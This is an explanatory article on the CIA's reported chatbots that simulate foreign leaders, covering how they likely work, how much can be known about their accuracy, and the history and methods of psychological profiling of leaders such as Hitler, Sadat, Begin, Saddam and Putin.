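# The CIA's AI Simulations of Foreign Leaders

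## What is known about the CIA's leader chatbots

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) has built chatbots that answer questions as foreign presidents and prime ministers. Each leader chatbot uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to play one named leader. CIA analysts, who write assessments for policymakers using secret and public information, question the chatbots to help anticipate what the real leaders will do.

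The chatbots support work that CIA analysts have done for decades, writing profiles that assess a foreign leader's background, beliefs, personality and likely behaviour. A chatbot will reply to any question within seconds, in the first person, including questions a profile's author did not think of. There is almost no public information on whether the CIA tool's replies resemble what a leader would actually say or do. The public record consists of two news reports fifteen months apart, some retellings of them, one remark by the agency's then chief technology officer, and speeches by senior officials about AI in general.

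### The reports of January 2025 and April 2026

The New York Times revealed the tool in January 2025, reporting that the CIA had developed it over the previous two years to let analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers "who answer back". The Star in Malaysia ran the report as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Nand Mulchandani, a startup founder who had become the CIA's first chief technology officer, called the tool a fantastic example of an app that the agency could "rapidly deploy and get out to production in a cheaper, faster fashion".

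In software, "production" means the version that real users work with, as opposed to a prototype, so at least some analysts presumably had access by January 2025. The rest of the remark is about cost and speed. Nobody the Times quoted claimed that the virtual leaders answer accurately.

The emphasis makes sense because the article was about how the CIA buys technology. Mulchandani unrolled for the reporter a six-foot chart of the approvals a company needs to win an agency contract. Juliane Gallina, head of the agency's digital innovation directorate, said that more companies would want to work with the CIA if it told them more about how it uses technology. The chatbot served as an example of successful procurement, so the account is good evidence that the tool existed and had users, but not of much else.

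Two years is a long time for work described as "rapid". Anyone can write instructions in an afternoon for a commercial chatbot to answer as a head of state. The time more likely went into approvals, secure networks and access to the agency's own documents, though the Times gave no breakdown.

By the Times's chronology, the work began in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The agency was guarded about such work at the time. In May 2024 the Associated Press reported, in an article that Fortune (2024) carried, that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available data and answers follow-up questions. Mulchandani would not name the companies whose models Osiris used or say whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on its classified networks. The leader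 chatbot had by then been in development for more than a year, according to the same chronology.

In April 2026, Politico called the simulated leaders "digital twins" and described them as drawing on public information and classified intelligence. The earlier Times article, as reprinted in The Star, did not specify what the chatbot draws on. It said that teams of analysts write the profiles by hand from spies' reporting and public information, and that the chatbot "helps do that work".

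Readers had blurred that distinction well before Politico's report. Depond's *With AI, the CIA creates doubles of foreign leaders*, a January 2025 rewrite of the Times story for a French science site, used the phrase "digital doubles" and said the replies drew on public data and agency intelligence. The claim that classified material feeds the chatbots therefore rests on Politico. It is plausible, since a tool without secret reporting would be of limited use to analysts who work with it daily, but the Times report supports the claim only indirectly.

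Two leaders have also been named, on weaker evidence. On 20 April 2026, the Azerbaijani news site Modern.az reported in a short item, *Putin's "twin" created* (2026), that the project covers Vladimir Putin of Russia and Xi Jinping of China. It gave no source. It also described the CIA as still "working on" the twins, fifteen months after Mulchandani had spoken of production. The discrepancy may mean that there is a second, more ambitious version of the tool, or it may just be loose wording. Putin and Xi are also the most obvious guesses, so it is hard to count the report as independent information.

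### What a language model does when it answers as a leader

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text. The training program takes a passage, has the model assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and adjusts the parameters to make the token that did come next slightly more probable. After many repetitions, the model's probabilities reflect grammar, facts, styles of argument and how particular people speak, to the extent that these help predict text. Developers then train the model further to answer questions and follow instructions, which turns it into a chatbot.

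To produce a reply, the system picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If *x* is everything the model has in front of it at the start, the probability of a reply made up of the words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is

P(reply | *x*) = P(*w*₁ | *x*) × P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *x*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

To make a model answer as a particular president, a developer can change the starting text, *x*, or the model's parameters. A persona prompt adds a description of the president to *x*, and retrieval adds passages that a search program has found in a document store. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on, for instance, the president's speeches. News stories often say that a chatbot is "trained on" a set of documents, which can mean that the documents were added to *x* or that they were used for fine-tuning.

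With retrieval, the analyst can see which passages the model received, and the agency can withhold a document from users who lack clearance for it. Fine-tuning spreads each document's influence across the model's parameters, which makes it hard to trace or remove. Mulchandani said in the Associated Press article in Fortune that analysts need to know "with absolute certainty" where information comes from. That requirement favours retrieval, and it is almost the only public hint about which method the CIA uses.

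If an analyst asks a simulated president whether he would accept a ceasefire along the present front line, the model produces a likely continuation of a text in which the president has just been asked that question. If its probabilities favour acceptance by 60 to 40, the analyst may get a flat yes, and a colleague who asks the same thing a minute later may get a flat no. Both replies will be fluent, and neither will show the probabilities. Those probabilities are also for text, and they describe the president's conduct only to the extent that what has been written by and about him matches what he does. Researchers have to test how closely it matches for each leader and each question.

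### Whether "digital twin" is the right name

The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a computer model of one particular object. An engine supplier, for example, may keep a twin of the engine on the left wing of one aircraft. Sensors measure the engine's temperatures, pressures and vibration, software updates the model to match, and engineers use the model to predict when a part will wear out. This continuing connection to one original distinguishes a twin from an ordinary simulation.

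A leader chatbot is meant to serve the same purpose. It concerns one person, and the agency wants predictions from it. Its builders could also update it with each new speech and intelligence report, but the CIA has not disclosed whether or how often they do. A chatbot set up in 2024 and never updated would be a snapshot from that year. The base model also becomes outdated. One that CIA researchers used in a 2025 experiment had no training data from after 2022, so they had to supply any later information in the starting text.

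The comparison between a leader chatbot and an engine's digital twin fails because the chatbot can't be tied to its original in the same way. The twin uses equations for the physical laws that govern the engine, and no one has such equations for a head of government. The engine's sensors measure the quantities that determine wear, whereas a leader's speeches are performances for an audience, which sometimes includes foreign intelligence services. Engineers can also compare the twin's predictions with the engine's readings every hour and correct the drift. Analysts have few chances to do the same, because leaders rarely make the decisions analysts most want to foresee, such as whether to invade or sign an agreement, and each decision comes in circumstances that will not recur.

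In *Has China cloned your congressman?*, a July 2026 opinion piece in The Spectator about models of American politicians, Garely calls the phrase misleading for a different reason: it suggests an attempt to copy a whole person. In Garely's view, a useful model only has to predict a politician better than a lobbyist, intelligence officer or diplomat can. That standard is sensible and more modest than the label, but Garely doesn't measure whether models of foreign leaders meet it. Garely also concedes that a model built from public data will reproduce the image that a politician and their advisers have manufactured. If Politico is right about the classified inputs, the CIA can partly offset this problem with intercepted or privately reported remarks, which are less rehearsed. However, those remarks are also patchier, and some come from sources with their own reasons to slant their accounts.

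"Leader chatbot" is the safer term. It describes what the analyst sees and makes no promise about fidelity.

### What the CIA's published research suggests

The closest thing to a technical account comes from a different project, Snow Globe, a system in which language models can play open-ended war games with people. The CIA's professional journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, released an article on it in December 2025. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit venture fund that the CIA helped to found, built the system, and a futures team in the agency's digital innovation directorate designed games for it. Snow Globe is unclassified and its code is public. Its only connection to the leader chatbot is the CIA itself, and the article gives its authors' own views. But the article shows how people close to the CIA simulated leaders during the same period.

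Andrea Brennan of In-Q-Tel and four colleagues report that they modelled some characters on historical foreign leaders, taking political leanings, leadership style and decision-making preferences from sites such as Wikipedia. They found that writing a character's description directly into the prompt gave them far more control than the choice of model did, and they were exploring document retrieval as a next step. In their article, they do not mention fine-tuning on a leader's words.

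Their experience also shows why it matters which model a chatbot runs on. Mistral 7B, a small open model that can run on modest local hardware, kept drifting toward diplomatic negotiation even when its assigned character would not have. GPT-3.5, a larger OpenAI model, did this less, and larger models generally captured a character's nuances better. If an analyst used a model with Mistral's bias to ask a simulated hardliner about a border dispute, the simulation would be more conciliatory than the real leader, and the analyst could not tell from the reply alone. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may not have this particular bias. They could still have a similar one, and outsiders cannot check for it while the CIA keeps its model's name secret.

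Snow Globe was built for war games, so its team could be less strict about accuracy. Brennan and colleagues even count hallucination, a model's production of plausible falsehoods, as an advantage, because a war game needs invented events that are consistent with each other. The same tendency is a defect in a tool for predicting what a living president will do. The CIA article is therefore a fair guide to how a leader chatbot might work, but a poor guide to how well it would predict a real leader's behavior.

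| Point | Reported | Inferred | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The Star: analysts talk to virtual presidents and prime ministers; the tool reached production by January 2025 | Some analysts had routine access by then | Number of users; whether any finished assessment has relied on it |
| Leaders covered | Modern.az: Putin and Xi, with no source | Leaders of the main US rivals come first | The list |
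| Source material | Politico: public information and classified intelligence | Hand-written leader profiles are among the inputs | Which documents; how often the agency updates them |
| Underlying model | Nothing | A commercial or open model, as in Osiris and Snow Globe | Name, version and supplier |
| Method | Nothing specific | Persona prompt with retrieval | Whether "trained on" means fine-tuning or retrieval |
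| Accuracy | Nothing | Nothing | Any comparison of the chatbot's answers with what leaders later did |

The entries about method are the most likely to be wrong. Snow Globe was a research project with a few players and no secrets to protect, and an agency with two years and a classified archive may have used quite different methods.

### The agency's wider AI programme

The leader chatbot is part of a large and growing AI effort that has continued through a change of administration. William Burns, CIA director until January 2025, said in the Times report in The Star that better AI models had helped analysts digest an "avalanche" of public information and that new tools were also helping them process material from clandestine sources. His successor, John Ratcliffe, told senators at his confirmation hearing that the agency had struggled to keep pace with private technology, and promised to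 expand what Burns had begun.

Deputy director Michael Ellis gave the fullest public account since then in a speech in Washington on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. A text on the blog Simple News Channel (2026), apparently a repost of Politico's coverage of the speech, calls the report "autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says that no humans were involved in writing it. Defense One says only that the agency used AI to generate the report, which would still allow for a person to have set the question or checked the result. Its article does not give the report's subject or readership.

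Ellis also announced AI "co-workers". Within a couple of years, every analytic platform at the agency is to include "a kind of classified version of generative AI", according to Simple News Channel. Defense One reports that Ellis wants it to draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards, and sort incoming material to flag trends. Ellis said that within a decade officers would manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, and would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". Ellis added that the agency would spread its business across several suppliers.

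Politico covered this speech in the same month as the digital twins, but the two stories concern different tools. A co-worker helps an analyst write about a foreign leader, and its mistakes appear in a draft alongside the evidence, whereas a leader chatbot plays the leader, so its output looks like evidence. Defense One's account of the speech does not mention simulated leaders.

Ellis's assurance that the co-workers "won't do the thinking for our analysts" matches the agency's established position. In remarks that Fortune (2024) published two years earlier, Mulchandani described generative AI as a co-pilot, useful for brainstorming and new ideas, and said the CIA was not looking for computers to do experts' jobs. A leader chatbot fits that description if analysts use it to think of reactions they had overlooked, but less well if they use it to predict a leader's reaction, which most accounts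 give as the tool's purpose.

Some people around the agency are considering uses of AI well beyond prediction. In the same issue of the CIA journal as the Snow Globe article, Rachel Grunspan, a retired CIA officer who once directed the agency's futures work, and two serving strategists describe three phases. AI first takes over routine data processing, then collaborates on analysis, and finally helps design operations to influence adversaries, test them in simulations, and adjust them as results come in. The essay is speculative, represents only its authors' views, and does not mention leader chatbots. But planners who wanted to test an influence operation before carrying it out would have an obvious use for a simulated target.

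The most recent official statements come from Ratcliffe, who spoke to a government and technology industry audience in Washington on 30 June 2026 (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He announced a new Directorate of Mission Systems for cybersecurity, data and infrastructure, and an "aggressive data sprint" to join up the agency's data and extend its AI tools (GovCIO Media, *AI Center Stage in New Federal Science, Intelligence Initiatives*). Joining up the data could matter more for leader chatbots than any new model would, because retrieval can only find documents that the system can reach. Ratcliffe also said that "only people can decide which is the right way to go" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

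CIA director Ratcliffe said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists. In remarks quoted by FedScoop, he said it would take "smart risks", experiment, and "course correct as we go". That is reasonable for many of the agency's AI tools, because an officer who doubts a machine-written summary can check the original document and find the mistake the same day. But a simulated leader's mistake can be found only once the real leader acts, which may be months later, and only if someone recorded the simulated answer beforehand. The CIA has not said whether anyone records these answers.

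## How intelligence agencies profile leaders they cannot examine

Intelligence analysts can almost never interview the foreign leaders they write about, so they rely on profiling at a distance, which means assessing a person's psychology from speeches, records and reports. US agencies have done this since the Second World War. Their profiles are probably among the inputs to the CIA's leader chatbots, and some are old enough for outsiders to compare with what the leaders went on to do.

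### What a profile contains and how analysts make one

The best-known practitioner was Jerrold Post, a psychiatrist who founded the CIA's Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior and later taught the method openly. In *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, Post (2003) called the full version a political personality profile. It opens with the leader's life story, set against the country's history. The analyst then describes the leader's personality, worldview and way of running a government, and finishes with an outlook on what the leader will probably do about issues that matter to the US government.

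The encyclopedia entry *Leadership analysis* includes a detailed outline for a profile. Under personality, the analyst estimates how strongly the leader wants power, achievement and close ties, how scrupulous the leader is, and why he or she sought office. A president who wants to wield power and one who wants a place in history may look equally ambitious, but they will accept different bargains. The outline also covers the leader's core beliefs and inner circle, including unofficial advisers. Military planners need other information, and the US Air Force book *Deterring International Rivals From War and Escalation* lists past uses of force, what the leadership values most, which retaliation it fears, and whether the leader tends to escalate when blocked.

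*Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979), a secret article that the CIA has since declassified, describes how the centre gathered its material. Staff read classified reporting, biographies and press profiles, and sent questions to officers abroad to fill the gaps. The richest material came from interviews with officials, soldiers and private citizens who had spent time with the leader. Diplomats' official reports dealt so heavily with current politics that many shrewd observations about a leader's manner were never written down, and could be lost when an administration left office.

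This took months, and leaders did not always stay in power that long. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter read a finished study of Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, on a Friday and asked for one on Shimon Peres, then the likely next prime minister of Israel, by Monday. Post's team had nothing prepared on Peres and was still writing the first draft when Menachem Begin won the election. Post listed several other leaders who had died, resigned or lost power at about the time his centre studied them.

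Analysts who cannot examine a leader may also be tempted to diagnose him. Mother Jones described a 2008 Pentagon study that concluded, from hours of video, that Vladimir Putin has Asperger's syndrome and that it affects all his decisions. The American Psychiatric Association has told its members since 1973 not to offer professional opinions on public figures they have not examined. Nobody could test the Pentagon study's diagnosis, and a policymaker who believed it would still not have known what Putin wanted. Political assumptions can do as much damage to a profile. In the same article, a source faulted the CIA's profile of the North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh for overstating his Marxism and underrating his nationalism.

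### Four profiles compared with events

Walter Langer was a psychoanalyst at the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime agency that preceded the CIA. In the spring of 1943, the agency's head, William Donovan, suggested that Langer assess Adolf Hitler and his hold on the German people, according to Stein's *Background to the Study*. Langer's group read the biographies, watched films of Hitler's speeches and collected whatever they could find about his health (Dekleva, *21st Century Leadership Analysis and Strategic Thinking*, 2023). In the final chapter of *A Psychological Profile of Adolph Hitler*, Langer considered how Hitler's career might end, including by natural death, assassination, a military revolt or capture, and judged suicide the "most plausible outcome". Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, about a week before Germany surrendered.

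The CIA's museum displays Langer's study and, in *A Psychological Analysis of Adolph Hitler by Walter Langer*, credits him with accurately predicting Hitler's suicide. The credit is fair, and Langer also ranked the alternatives, which few profilers do. But this is a single prediction about a man who had threatened suicide before, and Soviet troops were a few streets away when he killed himself. It also gave the Allies little help with anticipating what he would do in the meantime. The Harvard psychologist Henry Murray reached the same conclusion about suicide in an October 1943 report (Murray 1943), but this is weaker confirmation because the title page of Langer's study names Murray as a collaborator.

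In August 1978, Carter was about to spend days at Camp David, the presidential retreat, trying to get Begin and Sadat to make peace. On a visit to the CIA that month, he asked to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". Eight days later Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, forwarded brief profiles with a memo titled *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin* (1978).

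Post's centre had been following Sadat and Begin for more than a year. Diplomats who had negotiated with Sadat remembered that he loved the big picture and hated detail. Henry Kissinger, as secretary of state, had often got past technical deadlocks by appealing to Sadat's long-range goals. Few US officials knew Begin, but in his memoirs he described arguing with his Soviet jailers over points of the Soviet legal code. The analysts concluded that Sadat would make tactical concessions, over his advisers' objections if necessary, once he felt sure of his larger aims. Begin, they thought, was becoming more rigid. They also warned that the contrast between the two men would cause trouble if they negotiated together, and one senior official thought they should never be in the same room.

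Carter kept Begin and Sadat apart for most of the thirteen days at Camp David, carrying drafts from one to the other, and they signed the accords that led to a peace treaty in 1979. Carter told the CIA afterwards that he "wouldn't change a word" of the profiles.

Camp David is the strongest case for profiling, but it is hard to tell how much the profiles contributed. No one can test how the summit would have gone without them, and Carter's praise comes from an article by Post, who produced them. When the CIA reprinted the profiles in *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013), Carter, then 89, told an audience in Atlanta that the intelligence documents had convinced him that US expectations were too low, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. He was crediting a whole file of political and personality papers, not the profiles alone. The profiles described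 how each man negotiated, which Carter could use immediately. Post did not report any forecast of whether the summit would succeed.

By December 1990, four months into Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, Post had left the CIA for George Washington University. *Explaining Saddam* (Post, 1990), his statement to the House Armed Services Committee that month, described Saddam Hussein as a "judicious political calculator" rather than the madman of popular opinion. Post considered him patient and capable of reversing course, but ignorant of the world outside the Arab countries and surrounded by people too frightened to contradict him. By Post's account, they had reason to be afraid, because when Saddam asked for candid advice in 1982, a health minister suggested that he step down temporarily, and the minister's body was returned to his wife in pieces.

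Post predicted that Saddam would leave Kuwait only if he faced a credible threat to his power and reputation and believed he could withdraw without losing either. Post thought Saddam had almost certainly recognized the threat, and he saw signs that Saddam was looking for a way out.

The UN's deadline of 15 January 1991 passed with Iraqi troops still in Kuwait. A US-led coalition bombed Iraq for more than five weeks, and Saddam announced a withdrawal only after the ground offensive had begun. His forces fired missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia and set Kuwait's oil wells on fire, but did not use chemical weapons. He stayed in power for another twelve years.

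Post's conditions fit all this, but they would have fit a retreat in December equally well, because either outcome could be explained by whether Saddam had found a dignified exit. The statement was more useful as advice, since Post was urging Congress to combine a credible threat with a way out. His firmest claim was that Saddam had no wish to be a martyr and put survival first. American soldiers did find Saddam alive in a hiding place in December 2003, but by then he had twice ended up in a war with the United States that he could not win.

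Some of the sources for the CIA's psychological profile of Jean-Bertrand Aristide had a stake in what it concluded. Aristide, a Catholic priest, won Haiti's presidency in 1990 with 67.5 percent of the vote (Weiner, 1993, *Enable President Aristide's Return to Haiti*), and army officers overthrew him the next year. The CIA compiled the profile in 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The agency's Brian Latell presented it to a group of senators in a secure room at the Capitol on 20 October 1993, ten days before Aristide was due to return to office under a US-backed agreement.

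It was front-page news within a day. The New York Review of Books collected the leaks: severe mood swings, powerful psychiatric drugs, a stay in a Canadian psychiatric hospital in 1980, and a prediction that a restored Aristide would "rule with violence". Senator Jesse Helms announced that the CIA had confirmed Aristide was a psychopath.

Aristide denied the hospital stay and the drugs, and said he had not been in Canada in 1980. The Miami Herald investigated the hospital story and found it false, according to Sojourners' *Still Fighting for Democracy in Haiti* (1994). Many of the charges came at least partly from the officers who had deposed him, some of whom said they had found prescription bottles in his bedroom. A newspaper article that Canada-Haiti reposted traced other charges to a Canadian who had advised the military regime.

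The profile had some basis in fact. Aristide's followers had known for years that he suffered from depression. After gunmen massacred parishioners in his church in 1988, he fell into a long depression, a response that The New York Review of Books considered at least partly appropriate. Haitians saw his breakdowns as a sign of solidarity with the poor and loved him more for them, but the senators heard them described as evidence that he could not govern.

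US troops restored Aristide in October 1994. He disbanded the army and handed power to an elected successor in 1996. During his second presidency, from 2001, armed gangs loyal to him attacked opponents, and he left the country in 2004 during a rebellion. The warning about violence looked wrong for several years, but less so after the gang attacks. The most specific medical claim, which had sounded most like hard intelligence, was apparently false.

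These four cases are not a fair sample. Post told The GW Hatchet (2003) that Camp David was the high point of his career, and it was one of the few studies he could discuss. Outsiders hear about a profile when the agency is proud of it or when somebody leaks it, so they can't calculate how often the rest were right.

### Measuring beliefs from speech

Readers of Post's profiles had to trust his judgment. Another analyst with the same files might have written something quite different, and neither could have measured how much more rigid Begin was than Sadat. Political scientists have tried to fix these problems by counting words.

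Intelligence agencies mainly profile these leaders by measuring their operational code, which is a leader's beliefs about the political world and about which methods work in it. Nathan Leites developed the idea after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to understand how Soviet leaders negotiated. Alexander George later reduced it to ten questions. Five are about the nature of politics, such as whether it is essentially harmony or conflict and how far one person can steer history, and five are about method, such as how to choose goals and when to act. *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2017) describes the modern scoring system, which Stephen Walker and colleagues devised.

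A program searches a leader's speeches for transitive verbs, which describe acting on somebody or something, and records who is acting. "Self" covers the leader and the leader's own state, and "other" covers everyone else. The program also scores each verb. Support counts as +1, promises as +2 and rewards as +3, while opposition, threats and punishments count as −1, −2 and −3. Dyson and Parent give an example from Putin, speaking about Chechnya in 2000: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject is "we", so this is an act by the self, and using force is a punishment, so it scores −3.

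Three indices matter most. Suppose a president makes a speech with 80 such verbs. Others perform 40 of the acts, 10 cooperative and 30 hostile, and the president's own side performs the other 40, 24 cooperative and 16 hostile. The last three columns give the averages that Dyson and Parent report for Putin, for eleven leaders of major powers and for five leaders of what they call rogue states.

| Index | Formula | Invented president | Putin | Major powers | Rogue states |
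|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of the world (P-1) | (cooperative − hostile acts by others) ÷ all acts by others | (10 − 30) ÷ 40 = −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Preferred strategy (I-1) | (cooperative − hostile acts by self) ÷ all acts by self | (24 − 16) ÷ 40 = +0.2 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Sense of control (P-4) | acts by self ÷ all acts | 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

P-1 and I-1 run from −1 to +1, but zero is not neutral because politicians mostly describe politics in cooperative language. Even the rogue-state leaders average above zero on both. The invented president's strategy score of +0.2, though positive, is more hostile than the rogue-state average. A score therefore means little until an analyst compares it with other leaders' scores.

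These indices also don't measure how severe an act is. If the president's 24 cooperative acts are all mild appeals (+1) and the 16 hostile ones are all criticisms (−1), I-1 is +0.2, and it stays at +0.2 if the hostile acts are air strikes (−3) instead. A separate index, I-2, averages the values and divides by three. It would be about +0.07 with the criticisms and −0.2 with the air strikes.

Small samples also make the score less precise. If each of the 40 verbs is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of the president's P-1 is about 0.14, so a second speech by the same person in the same mood could easily score −0.3. Dyson and Parent avoided this problem by using more than a million words from Putin's speeches and interviews on 13 foreign policy topics, from the time he took over the presidency until the end of 2016.

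Dyson and Parent found that Putin's view of the world was, on average, indistinguishable from that of major-power leaders, with two exceptions. He was far more hostile when he talked about terrorism, and his sense of control was unusually high. Dyson and Parent connect this sense of control to a fear of disorder, which biographers trace to Dresden in 1989. Putin, then a KGB officer there, watched crowds take over as East German state power collapsed.

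Dyson and Parent found that Putin's P-1 score when speaking about the United States, the European Union and NATO averaged 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22, close to the rogue-state level, from 2014 to 2016. The drop came after he intervened in Ukraine, with no spike of hostility beforehand. They take this as evidence that Putin is an opportunist who found his justification afterwards, and it does count against the idea of a long-standing plan. But it also means that the scores gave no advance warning of the intervention.

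The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2022. The Loop's *The psychology of war* compared the 2000–2016 scores with two major speeches that Putin gave on Ukraine in the days before the full-scale invasion. The author chose those speeches because Moscow had repeatedly denied until then that it meant to invade, so the change in tone could be measured only once any listener could already hear it.

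Margaret Hermann's leadership trait analysis works in a similar way but measures personality and style. Hermann, who has a chapter in Post's handbook, scores seven traits, including need for power, distrust of others and self-confidence. She scores conceptual complexity, for instance, by comparing how often a leader uses words such as "possibility" and "approximately" with how often the leader uses words such as "absolutely" and "certainly". The analyst combines the traits to judge whether a leader respects or challenges constraints, how open the leader is to new information, and what motivates the leader. Hermann prefers interview answers to prepared speeches, because speeches may reflect a speechwriter's vocabulary rather than the leader's. Terkulova (2023), in *Leadership style and foreign policy*, applied the method to Putin and the invasion of Ukraine, but only after the event.

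Counting removes the analyst's whims, but also much of what the analyst knows. A program that scores verbs doesn't account for who was in the audience or whether the leader was being sarcastic. Luengas, in a thesis at Arizona State University, asks whether automated scoring is inaccurate for some types of politician. Herrington (2003), in *A Review of The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders*, found the statistical chapters of Post's handbook mostly unhelpful and the narrative profile of Saddam well worth reading. Many policymakers would probably agree, since a story about a health minister is easier to use than a score of 0.14, though it is much harder to check.

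### Whether public words reveal private beliefs

Both methods assume that what leaders say in public reflects what they think. Testing this assumption requires a record of the same leader talking in private, and few exist. John F. Kennedy left one because he had a taping system in the White House. In *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (2009), Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's public and private words and concluded that the public ones were a usable guide to his operational code.

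Earlier research on Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, however, found that his operational code differed between public and private sources and shifted as the crisis went on. The private material gave evidence of belligerence at the start. Both findings can be true, because a president's public and private beliefs may match well over a whole term but differ during the two weeks when a foreign government most wants to know them.

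Saddam left a much larger record. In 1981 he ordered his staff to record all telephone calls, exasperated by a confusing series of calls with his generals. He also taped meetings so that he could hold ministers to their promises. US forces captured the recordings after the 2003 invasion, and *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) catalogued them for the Pentagon. In 2014 Dyson and another political scientist, Alexandra Raleigh, ran 58,000 words of Saddam's private talk and 330,000 words of his public speech through the same software. They scored his view of others, his own strategy, his belief that he could control events and his conceptual complexity, overall and then separately for the United States, Iran and Israel.

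In 13 of the 16 comparisons, Saddam's public and private speech fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. He was hostile in both settings, for example. The clearest overall difference was that his reasoning was more complex in private. Dyson and Raleigh concluded that analysts can infer private beliefs from public speech, and their evidence is good for Saddam's general outlook.

Their figures for the United States are less reassuring. When Saddam spoke in public about Iraq's own conduct towards the United States, his strategy score was +0.37, meaning about 68 of every 100 acts he described were cooperative. In private the score was −0.14, or about 43 in 100. The gap is more than three standard deviations, the largest in the study. In public he also described the Americans as more hostile than he did among colleagues. Dyson and Raleigh regard most of these differences between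 his public and private speech as differences of degree, and the private material on the United States comes to only about 7,000 words, so the true gap may be smaller. But the strategy score measures what Saddam preferred to do about the United States, which an analyst in Washington would have wanted to know more than anything else in the study.

Saddam may also have been performing for his ministers, in which case the tapes are closer to public speech than to a record of his private beliefs. The published transcripts are selections, few tapes survive from 2002 and 2003, and findings about one dictator may not hold for politicians in general. Dyson and Raleigh add that knowing a leader's worldview is far from enough to predict a particular action on a particular date.

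### What secret intelligence can add

Public speech seems to reveal a leader's outlook better than his intentions, so secret sources should be most useful for learning his intentions. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, US agencies warned publicly of an invasion for weeks while the Kremlin denied it. They based those warnings mainly on troop movements and intelligence about Russian plans, and very little on Putin's choice of verbs.

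Secret reporting can also describe how a leader deals with the people around him, which speeches rarely show. In 1978 Post had accounts suggesting that Sadat would not accept reports that his goals were in trouble, and that his circle was shrinking to people who shared his optimism. Both directly affect a leader's decisions because they determine which facts reach him.

Sometimes private access only confirms the public record. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Moscow whom Dyson and Parent quote, attended almost every meeting President Obama held with Putin or Dmitry Medvedev over five years and could not remember NATO expansion ever coming up. Putin rarely talked about it in public in those years either.

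A study of a leader's character cannot establish facts such as which weapons he has, whether it draws on public or secret sources. In *Saddam Hussein*, Shaw (2003) built a profile from speeches and interviews given during the 1990 crisis and applied it to whether Saddam would possess, use or hand over weapons of mass destruction. Such a profile might help predict how he would use weapons he had. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found that he no longer had stockpiles, which the secret intelligence had also got wrong.

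Classified files can also contain unreliable claims that are already public. The New York Review of Books pointed out that virtually all the charges against Aristide had been public since the weeks after the 1991 coup. Two years later, senators still heard them presented as the findings of a secret briefing. An analyst questioning a chatbot built on that profile might not learn that Aristide's enemies had helped supply the material for it.

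### Whether individual leaders matter

Profiling a leader assumes that the leader makes the decisions. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, is the classic argument that this assumption is often wrong. Allison pointed out that people explain a state's actions as if one person had chosen them for a purpose, when much of what a government does comes from large organisations following routines. Soviet crews in Cuba, for example, built missile sites to the same pattern they used at home and hardly camouflaged them, which helped American spy planes to identify them. Nikita Khrushchev wanted the missiles kept secret, so the crews' standard procedure explains this far better than any choice of his. Other decisions are bargains between officials with rival interests, and the result may be something none of them wanted. On this view, even a perfect profile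 of Khrushchev would have left much of what the Soviet Union did unexplained.

In 1979, Post agreed that most decisions have several causes, but argued that the drive to act is strongest when a leader's psychological and political needs favor the same action. He thought personality should count most in unstructured negotiations between heads of government from different cultures, such as those at Camp David. This position is sensible, but Post offered no way to measure how much personality had counted in any given case.

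Economists have since found a way to measure leaders' influence on some outcomes. Leaders usually leave office for reasons connected with how their countries are doing, so comparing a country before and after a change of leader proves little. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, 2005) avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such a death has nothing to do with the economy. Growth changed more after these deaths than at other times, which is evidence that leaders are not interchangeable. The effect was concentrated in autocracies, where fewer people can overrule the leader. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the same economists, compared assassination attempts that killed the leader with attempts that narrowly failed. When the target was an autocrat, a successful attempt made a move towards democracy about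 13 percentage points more likely.

So at least some leaders matter, and they matter most in autocracies, the states the CIA most wants to understand. This strengthens the case for profiling leaders, but Jones and Olken could show only after the event that a new leader had made a difference. They could not predict the direction of the change. Autocracies are also where outsiders have the least reliable information about who advises the leader and what he thinks in private.

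Allison's objection is also stronger for some questions than for others. Analysts can reasonably use a profile of Xi Jinping to judge whether he would accept a particular compromise over Taiwan, because he would probably make that decision himself. But even Xi might not know how Chinese naval captains would behave in the first hours of a blockade, which depends on training, standing orders and radio contact.

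## How a language model is made to answer as a particular politician

To make a language model answer as a particular leader, a developer has to get the contents of that leader's written profile into the model. The common ways to do this are a persona prompt, retrieval and fine-tuning, and many systems combine them.

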